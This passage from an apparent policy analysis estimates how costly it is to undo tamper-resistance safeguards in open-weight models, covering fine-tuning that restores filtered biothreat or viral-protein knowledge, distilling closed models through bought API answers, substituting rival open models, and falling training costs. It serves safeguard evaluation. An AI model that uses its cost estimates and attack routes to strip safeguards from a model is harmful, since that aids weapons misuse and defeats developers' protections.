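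This is good evidence that task blocking is possible in at least one small case. But the defenders knew the harmful task in advance and had data for it. They did not test newer attacks, such as those that train a small set of added weights. They also measured only the data advantage and left compute to later work, so the experiment does not give a compute ratio.

The ratio depends partly on how the biographies were edited. In the original texts, pronouns revealed gender, so a randomly initialized model learned to identify it with over 90% accuracy from just ten examples. Pretraining could therefore give almost no advantage for blocking to remove. The researchers had to replace every pronoun with "they" or "their" to make the task hard enough to be worth blocking.

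### A lower ceiling for narrow capabilities

An attacker who wants to identify gender can train a small classifier from scratch, which takes far less computation than repeating BERT's pretraining. Building a model that can help with a biological weapon is harder, because the model first needs broad language and reasoning skills. But the attacker can skip that training if a general model is already available. Pretraining also covers material the attack doesn't need, such as poetry, tax law and dozens of languages. Full pretraining compute is therefore probably too high an upper bound on the durability of a safeguard that withholds one narrow subject.

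A fairer ceiling is the cost of teaching that subject to a general model that never learned it. If the two models are the same size, the parameters cancel as before:

lower ceiling, as a share of pretraining ≈ tokens needed to teach the subject ÷ pretraining tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6×10^23 FLOP, and adds a safeguard that takes 1.2×10^22 FLOP to undo, or 2% of pretraining compute. Suppose also that another developer has released an equally good general model that never saw the dangerous subject, and that teaching it the subject takes 200 billion tokens, which is also 1.2×10^22 FLOP. Both routes take the attacker the same compute, so the safeguard has already reached the lower ceiling of 2%. Raising its share to 10% would add no protection, because the attacker would use the other model instead. A safeguard that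 took only 0.1% of pretraining compute to undo would be at one twentieth of the ceiling, and making it up to 20 times stronger would add protection.

An attacker probably needs far fewer than 200 billion tokens. In O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat experiment, the loosest filter removed 0.9% of web documents, and many of those had little to do with weapons. If 2 billion tokens were enough in the example, the ceiling would be 0.02%. A rule that every safeguard must reach 1% would then require 50 times as much durability as could be useful.

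The suppression method in *DETER* shows how a safeguard can exceed this ceiling. Undoing it took about 20 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing filtering did. An attacker who could get both models would choose the filtered one, so most of the extra durability would be wasted.

Undoing data filtering means teaching the subject to a model that hasn't learned it, so the compute needed roughly equals the ceiling. A safeguard can exceed that ceiling only by obstructing learning, as Apple's lock does by making all fine-tuning slow.

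The lower ceiling applies only if the attacker can get a comparable general model. If the safeguarded model is much better than anything else available, the attacker must undo the safeguard, build a model of that quality, or accept a worse one. The ceiling is also less useful for broad capabilities. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit skills, such as offensive hacking, that are closely tied to beneficial ones. Hacking overlaps heavily with defensive security and presumably with ordinary programming, so teaching it to a model that knew none of these could take a large part of a pretraining run.

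Scarce data gives only limited support for the higher ceiling. An attacker who has trouble finding text on a dangerous subject will usually need the same text to retrain a filtered model as to teach a rival model, so obtaining it adds about the same expense to both options. A safeguard that leaves the knowledge in the model is an exception, because an attacker may be able to recover that knowledge with very little text.

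### Distilling a stronger model

An attacker can distill a stronger model without having its weights, by buying its answers through an API and training a student on them.

Suppose the attacker buys 10 billion tokens of answers at $15 per million, for a total of $150,000, and uses them to fine-tune an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. One pass through the answers takes 4.2×10^21 FLOP, or about 2,900 GPU-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation. At $3 per hour, the training costs less than $9,000. An evaluator who counted only the attacker's FLOP would miss about 94% of the total cost, so dollars are a better unit for this option.

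The price is low because someone else has already pretrained the student. If the attacker started with random weights and bought 10 trillion tokens of training text at the same rate, the text alone would cost $150 million.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies described distillation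 as the core of the companies' development strategy and concluded that it had made training a leading model much faster and cheaper.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. If they are right, anyone who uses that figure as the cost of training a similar model from scratch will underestimate the actual cost.

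The advisory's dates are hard to reconcile with its list of models. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they said DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the two models' release dates as August and September 2025 in its model database. The error could be in either the dates or the list, and it doesn't disprove the wider accusation.

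Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents for a report that AsiaOne published in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

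The amounts of data are consistent with either view. Five billion tokens would be 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run, so the companies still had to do nearly all of that training themselves. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training. Reuters described one project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 9×10^18 FLOP, which is less than the biothreat attack on O'Brien and colleagues' much smaller model took. To settle the dispute, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled answers.

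The answer matters for the minimum-cost rule. If the US official is right, bought answers can replace much of what a leading developer spends, and distillation is good value for any organisation that can pretrain a decent model. If the other two are right, the organisation also needs strong engineers and good data of its own. Either way, a full campaign of this kind is realistic for large companies and states. A small group could manage something like the Shanghai project, but would need someone else's model to fine-tune.

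An attacker would also struggle to obtain the dangerous knowledge itself through distillation. The agencies listed skills such as software engineering, mathematics, legal work and creative writing, but did not mention weapons. A closed model's developer can screen requests about weapons, so an attacker would probably have to distill general ability and teach the dangerous subject separately. The agencies also recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers sent to them, which would make distillation less productive.

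An attacker who could not run such a campaign may still benefit from someone else's. The agencies accused Moonshot AI of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download.

### Downloading a rival open model

Adapting another open model may take almost no work, because someone else has often already done it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Henderson and colleagues had raised the same problem for restrictions on who may use a model, since malicious actors can switch to an equally capable open model if even one exists.

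The quality of the substitute an attacker can get depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the best open models' scores on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports an average lag of four months from January 2026 on Epoch AI's own index, slightly more than Epoch AI measured in October 2025.

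The lag can be longer when the test questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to well-known tests. If so, the public scores overstate how good these models are as substitutes.

Lags in general ability may also differ from lags in dangerous skills. Hacking is the best-measured example:

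- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, measured shorter lags on 70 narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before. In the institute's 2025 tests, open models had been six to ten months behind.
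- Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. In a hacking assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, published as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did far worse. It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported.

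So an evaluator can't assume that two models with similar general scores are equally useful for an attack. The lag in knowledge of biological weapons could be shorter or longer than any of these.

The lag between closed and open models limits how long a safeguard in a stolen closed model can matter. If the best open model reaches the same dangerous capability six months later without a durable safeguard, even a perfect safeguard in the stolen model delays attackers by only about six months. The delay is longer if the thief takes an unreleased model, since Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores in private well before their public models did.

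An open-weight model should be compared with other open models, and sometimes one that is at least as capable is already available. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, about four weeks after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the index that Raschka used. Similarly, OpenAI released the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss in August 2025, 11 days after Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scores higher on Epoch AI's index, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. More durable safeguards in Ergo or gpt-oss would have done little to stop an attacker who needed only that level of general ability, unless the Chinese models' safeguards were equally durable.

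Epoch AI's data also show that a percentage of the original training compute can be misleading. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a closed model released in July 2025, though it labels this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released the following January, has about the same score and took an estimated 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, or 1.2% as much. If someone had stolen Grok 4 and used 2% of its training compute to remove its safeguards, they would have used more compute than Moonshot AI needed to train Kimi K2.5. The thief could have avoided doing either by waiting six months and downloading Kimi K2.5. Part of the difference arises because the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls from year to year. If Moonshot AI distilled other models to build Kimi K2.5, the 1.2% also leaves out their contribution.

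### Whether other companies' models should count

The minimum-cost rule follows from what an attacker would do, but it is less clear that a developer should be allowed to use it to justify a weak safeguard. Assessing marginal risk means judging a release by the danger it adds to what is already available. By this standard, a developer could release a model without durable safeguards if the model is no more dangerous than existing open ones.

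Anthropic rejected that reasoning in its 2023 policy. It left other companies' language models out of its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", and held that a catastrophic risk from those models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The footnote that excluded them allowed the baseline to change for other reasons, so Anthropic could move a model to a lower safety level if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became more widely available.

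There is a good argument for this exclusion. Suppose five companies are each about to release an equally dangerous open model. Once one has done so, each of the other four can truthfully claim that its release adds almost no risk. If one company builds in a durable safeguard, attackers use another company's model, so the safeguard seems to achieve nothing. Attacks become harder only when all five models have durable safeguards, and a rule based on marginal risk gives no company a reason to add one first.

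Small increases in danger can also add up across releases. If every new open model is 5% more dangerous than the best one before it, each release passes a test that allows small increases, but the danger doubles after 15 releases.

Durable safeguards take money to build and can make a model worse at legitimate work, as TAR did. If attackers can already download the same capability elsewhere, the safeguard can leave users with a worse model without making anyone safer. An assessment that ignores that alternative would overstate what the safeguard achieves, and might lead a government to fund the safeguard when the money would do more good in vaccines or disease surveillance.

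In the same policy, Anthropic said it might substantially loosen its restrictions because of what other developers were doing, but competition alone would not be enough. It would take an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would first have consulted governments, and would have made its case public as far as possible.

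The two positions are compatible if they are applied to separate questions. An evaluator predicting how much a safeguard will hinder attackers has to include rival models, because attackers will use them. But a regulator deciding what each developer owes the public has good reason to exclude those models, or at least to put the burden of proof on the developer. A company that relies on a rival model to justify its release should have to show that the rival gives attackers the same help with the dangerous task itself. A similar general score would not be enough, as Kimi K3's results show.

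## Correcting the ratio for falling training costs

The cost ratio compares an attack with a training run that happened in the past, and repeating that run gets cheaper every year. Suppose a model cost $10 million to train, and undoing its safeguard cost $100,000 at release, a ratio of 1%. Three years later, cheaper chips have cut the price of the attack to $36,000. Cheaper chips and better training methods together have cut the price of training an equal model to $135,000. The attack now costs 0.36% of what the developer spent, but 27% of what a newcomer would have to spend. These percentages are two different ratios:

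original-cost ratio = circumvention cost today ÷ what the model cost to train

current-cost ratio = circumvention cost today ÷ what training an equal model would cost today

The original-cost and current-cost ratios are equal on the day of release and diverge as training costs fall. Only the current-cost ratio matters to an attacker deciding whether to retrain, because the attacker would have to pay current prices. The original-cost ratio is easier to calculate because its denominator never changes. To calculate the current-cost ratio, an evaluator needs to know how fast training costs have fallen, and estimates are poor for half of that decline.

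### How fast training gets cheaper

Hardware is the better-measured half of the fall in training costs. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by their inflation-adjusted cost. Between early 2023 and late 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers a longer period, starting in the mid-2000s. It found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years and release prices every 5.03 years, which works out to a rise of about 40% a year in performance per dollar.

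An attacker may gain less than this in the short run. Epoch AI used chips' theoretical top speeds and purchase prices, but most attackers would rent chips. Nearly all the improvement came from new chips. Epoch AI estimated that the price of Nvidia's older H100 fell only from $30,000 to $26,000 in two years. Memory has also improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed, so training runs limited by memory get cheaper more slowly.

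The other half is usually called algorithmic progress, although it includes better data as well as better methods. Researchers measure it by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The common figure of 3× a year comes from this estimate.

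Later estimates are mostly higher and even less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 50×. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gave a central estimate of 10×, but individual results ranged from 2× to 400×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reached its figure by tracking the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability, then averaging the trends with subjective weights. Gundlach gave a lower estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, of about 1.6× when the data and model size stay fixed.

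Part of the spread comes from limited data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a 244-million-fold improvement per year. Some statistical models avoid such implausible results by assuming that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Ho concedes that this assumption is false. He also reports a critic's argument that his own earlier estimate of the growth rate might be up to nine times too high.

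Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the rate at 3× or 4× a year. One is Epoch AI's figure for pretraining, and another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third, *The Price of Progress* (2025), based its estimate on the price of running models, not training them.

The most important complication for small attackers is that efficiency gains can depend on scale. Ho describes experiments in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If many innovations work like this, the headline rates apply to large training runs, and an attacker with $10,000 to spend would benefit less.

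### Keeping an attack above $10,000 for three years

An informal 2026 analysis of tamper resistance, which is also the source of the $200 estimate for a 10,000-step attack, examines how long any safeguard could remain expensive to undo. Its assumptions are that hardware makes training 1.4 times cheaper each year and that algorithms make it 3 times cheaper, for a combined rate of 4.2×. It uses the hardware rate alone as a conservative minimum.

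The example was Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters that learned from the DNA of more than 128,000 species instead of from text. In 2025, researchers used it to design a virus that infects bacteria, then made the virus in a laboratory and found that it worked. Training Evo 2 cost an estimated $10 million. The time until an equal model costs some lower amount is:

years = ln(cost today ÷ lower amount) ÷ ln(yearly rate)

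If the cost falls 4.2× a year, it drops below $100,000 after ln(100) ÷ ln(4.2) = 3.2 years and below $10,000 after 4.8 years. The analysis gave about 4 and 6 years, which is longer than its own rates imply. With hardware progress alone, the same declines take 13.7 and 20.5 years.

These dates apply to any safeguard on Evo 2. Even if undoing it took as much compute as the entire training run, an attacker could get the same capability for under $10,000 within five years by training a new model. That date depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. With Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 1.49×, it comes after 2.6 years at Ho's 10× and after 8 years at Gundlach's 1.6×.

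The analysis then turned the question round and asked how much an attack must cost today to stay above an attacker's budget for three years:

cost needed today = attacker budget × (yearly rate)^years

For a $10,000 budget and a rate of 4.2×, the answer is $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $741,000 (rounded to $700,000 in the analysis). With hardware progress alone, it is about $27,000. The $200 attack falls short by a factor of 3,700 in the first case and 137 in the second.

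The higher figure is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that algorithmic progress makes attacks cheaper as fast as it makes training cheaper. It also counts only the cost of computation. If suitable text costs an attacker $20,000 to assemble, as it might for the biology papers in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the attack will cost more than $10,000 however far chip prices fall, until somebody shares the text. According to the analysis, the need for skilled labour is also a fragile barrier, since AI companies are building agents that can do this kind of engineering.

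### How the cost of an attack grows with model size

A safeguard that costs $200 to undo on a small model might cost far more on a large one. The analysis represented this with a power law:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

Here C₀ is the known circumvention cost for a model with N₀ parameters, C is the cost for a model with N parameters, and k determines how steeply the cost rises with model size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2.

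Suppose undoing a safeguard costs $10,000 on a model with 7 billion parameters, and a developer wants the same kind of safeguard to last three years on a model with 70 billion. At 4.2× a year, the attack must cost $741,000 today:

$10,000 × 10^k = $741,000, so k = log₁₀(74.1) ≈ 1.87

Starting from $200 instead, k would have to be about 3.6. For a model with 700 billion parameters, 1.8 would be enough.

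An attack that needs the same amount of text at every model size has a k of about 1, and compute-optimal pretraining has a k of 2. If an attack's k is between 1 and 2, the attack takes more compute as model size increases, but the cost ratio falls.

The analysis found no published measurements from which to estimate k, but some now exist. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford reported that relearning took a falling share of pretraining compute, which implies a k below 2. In *DETER*, undoing the suppression method took 0.39 million tokens on a model with 113 million parameters and 2.09 million on one with 1.03 billion, which gives a k of roughly 1.8. For data filtering alone, the number of tokens fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, which gives a k of roughly 0.9.

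An exponent of 1.8 is close to what the worked example requires, but the starting cost is tiny. Processing 2.09 million tokens on the largest *DETER* model would take an H100 running efficiently about half a minute, which costs about 3 cents at $3 per hour. Extending the trend to 70 billion parameters puts the cost of the attack at about $45. This extrapolation is very rough, partly because the researchers used weaker suppression on the largest model than on the others. Still, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 200 for the attack to cost even $10,000 today.

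In the most direct test, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on viral proteins until they performed as well as models trained on unfiltered data. An exaFLOP in the table is 10^18 FLOP.

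| Parameters | Compute for full recovery |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOP |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOP |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOP |

The ranges are wide because the team tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. They imply a k of about 1.2 to 1.5 between the smallest and largest of these models. Recovery on the largest model cost $47 to $79 in H100 time at $4 per hour. Extending the trend to 70 billion parameters gives a cost of roughly $1,800 to $8,200, so the attack would be within a $10,000 budget from the start. The team trained each model only once. It also tested only fine-tuning that updates every weight, so cheaper attacks may exist.

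Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took a larger share of pretraining tokens in larger models, which they note contradicts Rathi and Radford. How each team trained its models could explain much of the difference. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so pretraining compute rose only in proportion to model size, and the ratio rises for any k above 1. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so the ratio would have risen only if k exceeded 2.

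Maiwald and colleagues also start from a lower attack cost for language models. They interpret the 17 hours on two chips that O'Brien and colleagues reported as the total for all four attacks, which puts one attack at about $50 instead of $200. If they are right, the k needed for a 70-billion-parameter model rises from 3.6 to about 4.2.

### When the attack and the training run get cheaper at different rates

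How the current-cost ratio changes depends on whether better algorithms help the attacker as much as they help someone training a new model. Cheaper chips help both equally, so they cancel out:

current-cost ratio after *t* years = *r* × (*A* ÷ *a*)^*t*

Here *r* is the ratio at release, *A* is the yearly gain from algorithms in training a new model, and *a* is the yearly gain in attacking the old one. The table covers the $10 million model with the $100,000 attack, with yearly gains of 1.4× for hardware and 3× for training algorithms.

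| Years since release | Training an equal model | Attack, if algorithms help it equally | Attack, if only hardware helps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $100,000 (1%) | $100,000 (1%) |
| 2 | $567,000 | $5,700 (1%) | $51,000 (9%) |
| 3 | $135,000 | $1,350 (1%) | $36,000 (27%) |
| 4.2 | $24,000 | $240 (1%) | $24,000 (100%) |

If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for pretraining and for the attack by the same factor, the ratio stays the same. An evaluator who recalculated it every year would report 1% each time, even as the attack went from requiring a funded group to being affordable for almost anyone. The attack's cost would fall below $10,000 after 1.6 years.

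If algorithms help only the training of new models, the ratio triples every year, and retraining becomes as cheap as the attack after:

crossover time = ln(1 ÷ *r*) ÷ ln(3)

That is 1 year for a safeguard that starts at one third, 2.1 years for one that starts at 10%, and 4.2 years for one that starts at 1%. From then on, an attacker does at least as well by training a new model.

A rising ratio is therefore a sign that the safeguard is becoming obsolete. In the last column of the table, the price of the attack falls by three quarters, and the ratio rises only because the price of training a new model falls even faster. A fixed threshold can therefore give perverse results. A safeguard that starts at 0.2% fails a 1% test at release but passes it about 18 months later, when it costs less to undo than ever.

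A stronger safeguard reaches the crossover sooner because the cost of undoing it starts closer to the price of retraining, but it never gives the attacker a cheaper route than a weaker safeguard would. On the $10 million model, a safeguard that starts at one third costs 33 times as much to undo as one that starts at 1%. After three years, an attacker facing the stronger safeguard would retrain for $135,000, while one facing the weaker safeguard would pay $36,000 to undo it. The stronger safeguard's advantage has by then shrunk to less than fourfold, and after 4.2 years it is gone. A developer deciding how much to spend on durability should expect most of the benefit early.

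Because the estimates of algorithmic progress disagree so much, the crossover dates do too:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Starting at one third | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 2.3 years | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 3× (Epoch AI's earlier estimate) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 60× (MIRI) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The truth probably lies between the two cases. An attacker can't easily give an old model a new architecture, but can fine-tune it with a better training algorithm or better data. If attacks become 1.5× more efficient each year while training becomes 3× more efficient, a safeguard that starts at 1% reaches the crossover after 6.6 years instead of 4.2. A falling ratio would mean that the compute needed for attacks was falling faster than the compute needed for training, for example because someone had found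 a better attack.

### Whether buying time is enough

A safeguard that lasts only a few years could still be worth having if other defences are ready by the time it fails. The tamper-resistance analysis made this argument using three years as an example, but did not specify how much time defenders need.

*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* favours controls on the physical steps towards a biological weapon, such as DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and controlled materials. These controls depend much less on how durable a model's safeguards are, or on whether its weights are public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to models and to the data needed to retrain them. Their results give some support to data controls, because the models became good at a family of viruses only by training on that family. However, most of the relevant protein data is already public.

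The argument works only if these measures arrive in time. If laboratories need five years to start screening all DNA orders and the safeguard holds for three, attackers face neither obstacle for two years. Preparation time also matters. If developing a safeguard takes two years and persuading companies to adopt it takes another, training will already be about 74 times cheaper by then, at the analysis's combined rate.

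A rival open model without the safeguard could end the delay well before the crossover. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less in general ability. These models are small, so fine-tuning them takes little compute.

It is also unclear whom a $10,000 barrier would stop. According to the analysis, making a pathogen and turning it into a weapon costs money too. Another $10,000 may not deter people who can afford that work, while the rest may never get far enough for the model's help to matter. The barrier is most useful against people who have the skill and equipment but little cash, and nobody has shown how many of them there are.

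Faster research would shorten any delay a safeguard provides. METR, an independent evaluator, spent August to October 2026 studying progress inside Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

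If efficiency gains doubled their pace in the same way, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 9 a year (3 × 3) instead of 3. A safeguard that starts at 1% would then reach the crossover after 2.1 years. Under the analysis's assumptions, for an attack to still cost more than $10,000 after three years, it would have to cost $10,000 × (1.4 × 9)³, or about $20 million, today. That is twice what Evo 2 cost to train, so no safeguard on it could last that long. Even a pace 1.3 times as fast would raise the required cost today from $741,000 to about $2 million.

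METR measured how fast one company's models improve, not how fast an existing capability gets cheaper for everyone else. That pace also may not last. Ho argues that many efficiency gains appear only when developers also train larger models, so faster research could run short of compute. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, even millions of automated researchers would be hard to coordinate.

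AI could also speed up the defenders' work, for example by helping to design vaccines. But rules for DNA orders need legislation, and vaccines need trials and factories. Those steps will probably speed up less than software research, so a given safeguard would cover a smaller part of the time defenders need.

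## Choosing between relative and absolute budgets and reporting the result

An evaluator can require the cost of undoing a safeguard to exceed a share of the pretraining cost, a fixed sum, or both, and this choice often determines whether the safeguard passes. If the threshold is 1% of the pretraining cost, a safeguard that costs $2 million to undo fails on a model that cost $1 billion to train, even though an attacker with $1 million couldn't afford to undo it. On a model that cost $40,000 to train, the same threshold is only $400, so a safeguard that costs $500 to undo passes even though almost anyone could pay that.

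### A 1% rule at three training costs

The table applies a 1% threshold to three models and compares the resulting budgets with what two attackers could spend. The cheapest model costs roughly as much as one of O'Brien and colleagues' research models, and the middle one costs about as much as Evo 2.

| Training cost | 1% threshold | Attacker with $10,000 | Attacker with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
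| $40,000 | $400 | Too lenient: attacker has 25 times the threshold | Too lenient: attacker has 2,500 times the threshold |
| $10 million | $100,000 | Demands 10 times the attacker's budget | Too lenient: attacker has 10 times the threshold |
| $1 billion | $10 million | Demands 1,000 times the attacker's budget | Demands 10 times the attacker's budget |

A 1% threshold matches an attacker's budget only if the model cost 100 times that budget to pretrain. For the attacker with $10,000, that is a $1 million model, and for the attacker with $1 million, it is a $100 million model. A safeguard on a cheaper model can pass the test even though the attacker can afford to undo it, while one on a more expensive model can fail even though the attacker can't afford the attack.

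Changing the percentage does not solve this, because each model would need a different one. To match the $10,000 attacker, the threshold would have to be 25% for the cheapest model, 0.1% for the middle one and 0.001% for the most expensive. No share of the $40,000 model's compute would be high enough to match the $1 million attacker, who could train that model from scratch 25 times.

### When a share works better

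A relative budget is most useful in research, where most test models are small. Every safeguard on a $40,000 model would fail a $1 million test, and nearly all would fail a $10,000 test, so an absolute budget would not distinguish a promising method from a useless one. A relative budget also allows rough comparisons between models of different sizes, if researchers report how many tokens per parameter each model was trained on.

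Extrapolating from a small model to a large one is riskier. Suppose undoing a safeguard takes 0.5% of pretraining compute on the $40,000 model, or $200. If the share stays the same, undoing it on the $1 billion model will cost $5 million, more than the $1 million attacker can spend. If the share halves with every tenfold rise in training cost, it will fall to about 0.024%, and the attack will cost about $237,000. Published results don't settle which assumption is better, since the share fell as Rathi and Radford's language models got larger but rose as Maiwald and colleagues' protein models did.

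Two benchmarks give further reason why researchers should measure a safeguard at several model sizes before predicting how it will perform on a much larger model. *TamperBench* found that fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters to a harmfulness score of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same type of attack. The refusal training was no more durable in the larger model. *TamperTest* scored eleven models and found no relation between size and resistance. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters did better than both the 0.6-billion and the 4-billion versions. However, *TamperTest*'s scores come from 500-step attacks and only 100 questions per test, and they don't measure how much compute a successful attack needs.

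### When a fixed sum works better

An absolute budget is the better choice when the question is whether a safeguard stops a particular attacker. Safes are rated similarly. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't depend on what the safe cost to build. A shop owner whose guards arrive within ten minutes knows that the rating is good enough against burglars with those tools.

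RAND also defined its five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should stop. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs, one at SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and one at SL5 top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. RAND chose predefined levels partly because organisations that set their own requirements can have "wildly different conceptions" of adequate security. Such differences may be acceptable when a mistake harms only the organisation, but not when it harms the public.

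These levels can help an evaluator choose a budget for a closed model. If a developer reaches SL3, the thieves most likely to succeed are leading state-backed groups, and the largest operations on this scale have budgets of up to $1 billion. A test against a $10,000 attacker is a poor measure of what these groups could do, but it becomes relevant if they publish the stolen weights. For an open-weight model, that test is relevant from the day of release.

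A budget fixed in dollars needs a date, because the same attack gets cheaper every year. A budget fixed in FLOP also goes out of date. At $3 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $10,000 buys about 4.8×10^21 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. If hardware performance per dollar improves by 1.4× a year, the same money will buy about 1.3×10^22 FLOP three years later. A regulator who wanted to stop an attacker with the same amount of money would have to keep raising the FLOP limit.

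### Requiring both

In a combined test, the attack must cost more than the higher of the two thresholds:

required cost = max(share × training cost, attacker budget)

With a share of 1% and a budget of $1 million, the required cost is $1 million for the $10 million model and $10 million for the $1 billion model. The $40,000 model can't pass. This test follows from the comparison above and is not a published proposal. The final text of California's SB 1047 also combined two figures, but both were fixed.

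The fixed sum protects against errors in the estimated training cost. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train, but the evaluator leaves out a teacher model and estimates $10 million. An attack that costs $200,000 then appears to be 2% of the training cost instead of 0.2%. The safeguard wrongly passes the 1% test but still fails the $1 million test.

Setting the budget as a share of pretraining compute protects against underestimating the attacker. Suppose the evaluator assumes a budget of $1 million, but a thief is willing to spend $5 million on a stolen model that cost $1 billion to pretrain. A safeguard that costs $2 million to undo would pass a test with the $1 million budget but fail one with a budget of 1% of the pretraining cost, or $10 million. That failure is a useful warning, because the thief could get an unguarded version of the model for 0.2% of what the developer spent.

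But the combined test rejects some safeguards that would stop every attacker the evaluator is worried about, so the evaluator should publish both results instead of a single verdict. In a decision about releasing a model, the result for the fixed sum deserves more weight, because it shows whether these attackers can afford the attack. If a safeguard fails only the test based on a share of pretraining compute, that is a reason to check whether the assumed budget is too low.

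### What developers must disclose

To calculate a share, outsiders need the model's pretraining compute, or its parameter and token counts, along with an explanation of what the figures include. If the attack updates every weight, the token count alone is enough. Without this information, they must use estimates or a fallback like the one in the EU guidelines.

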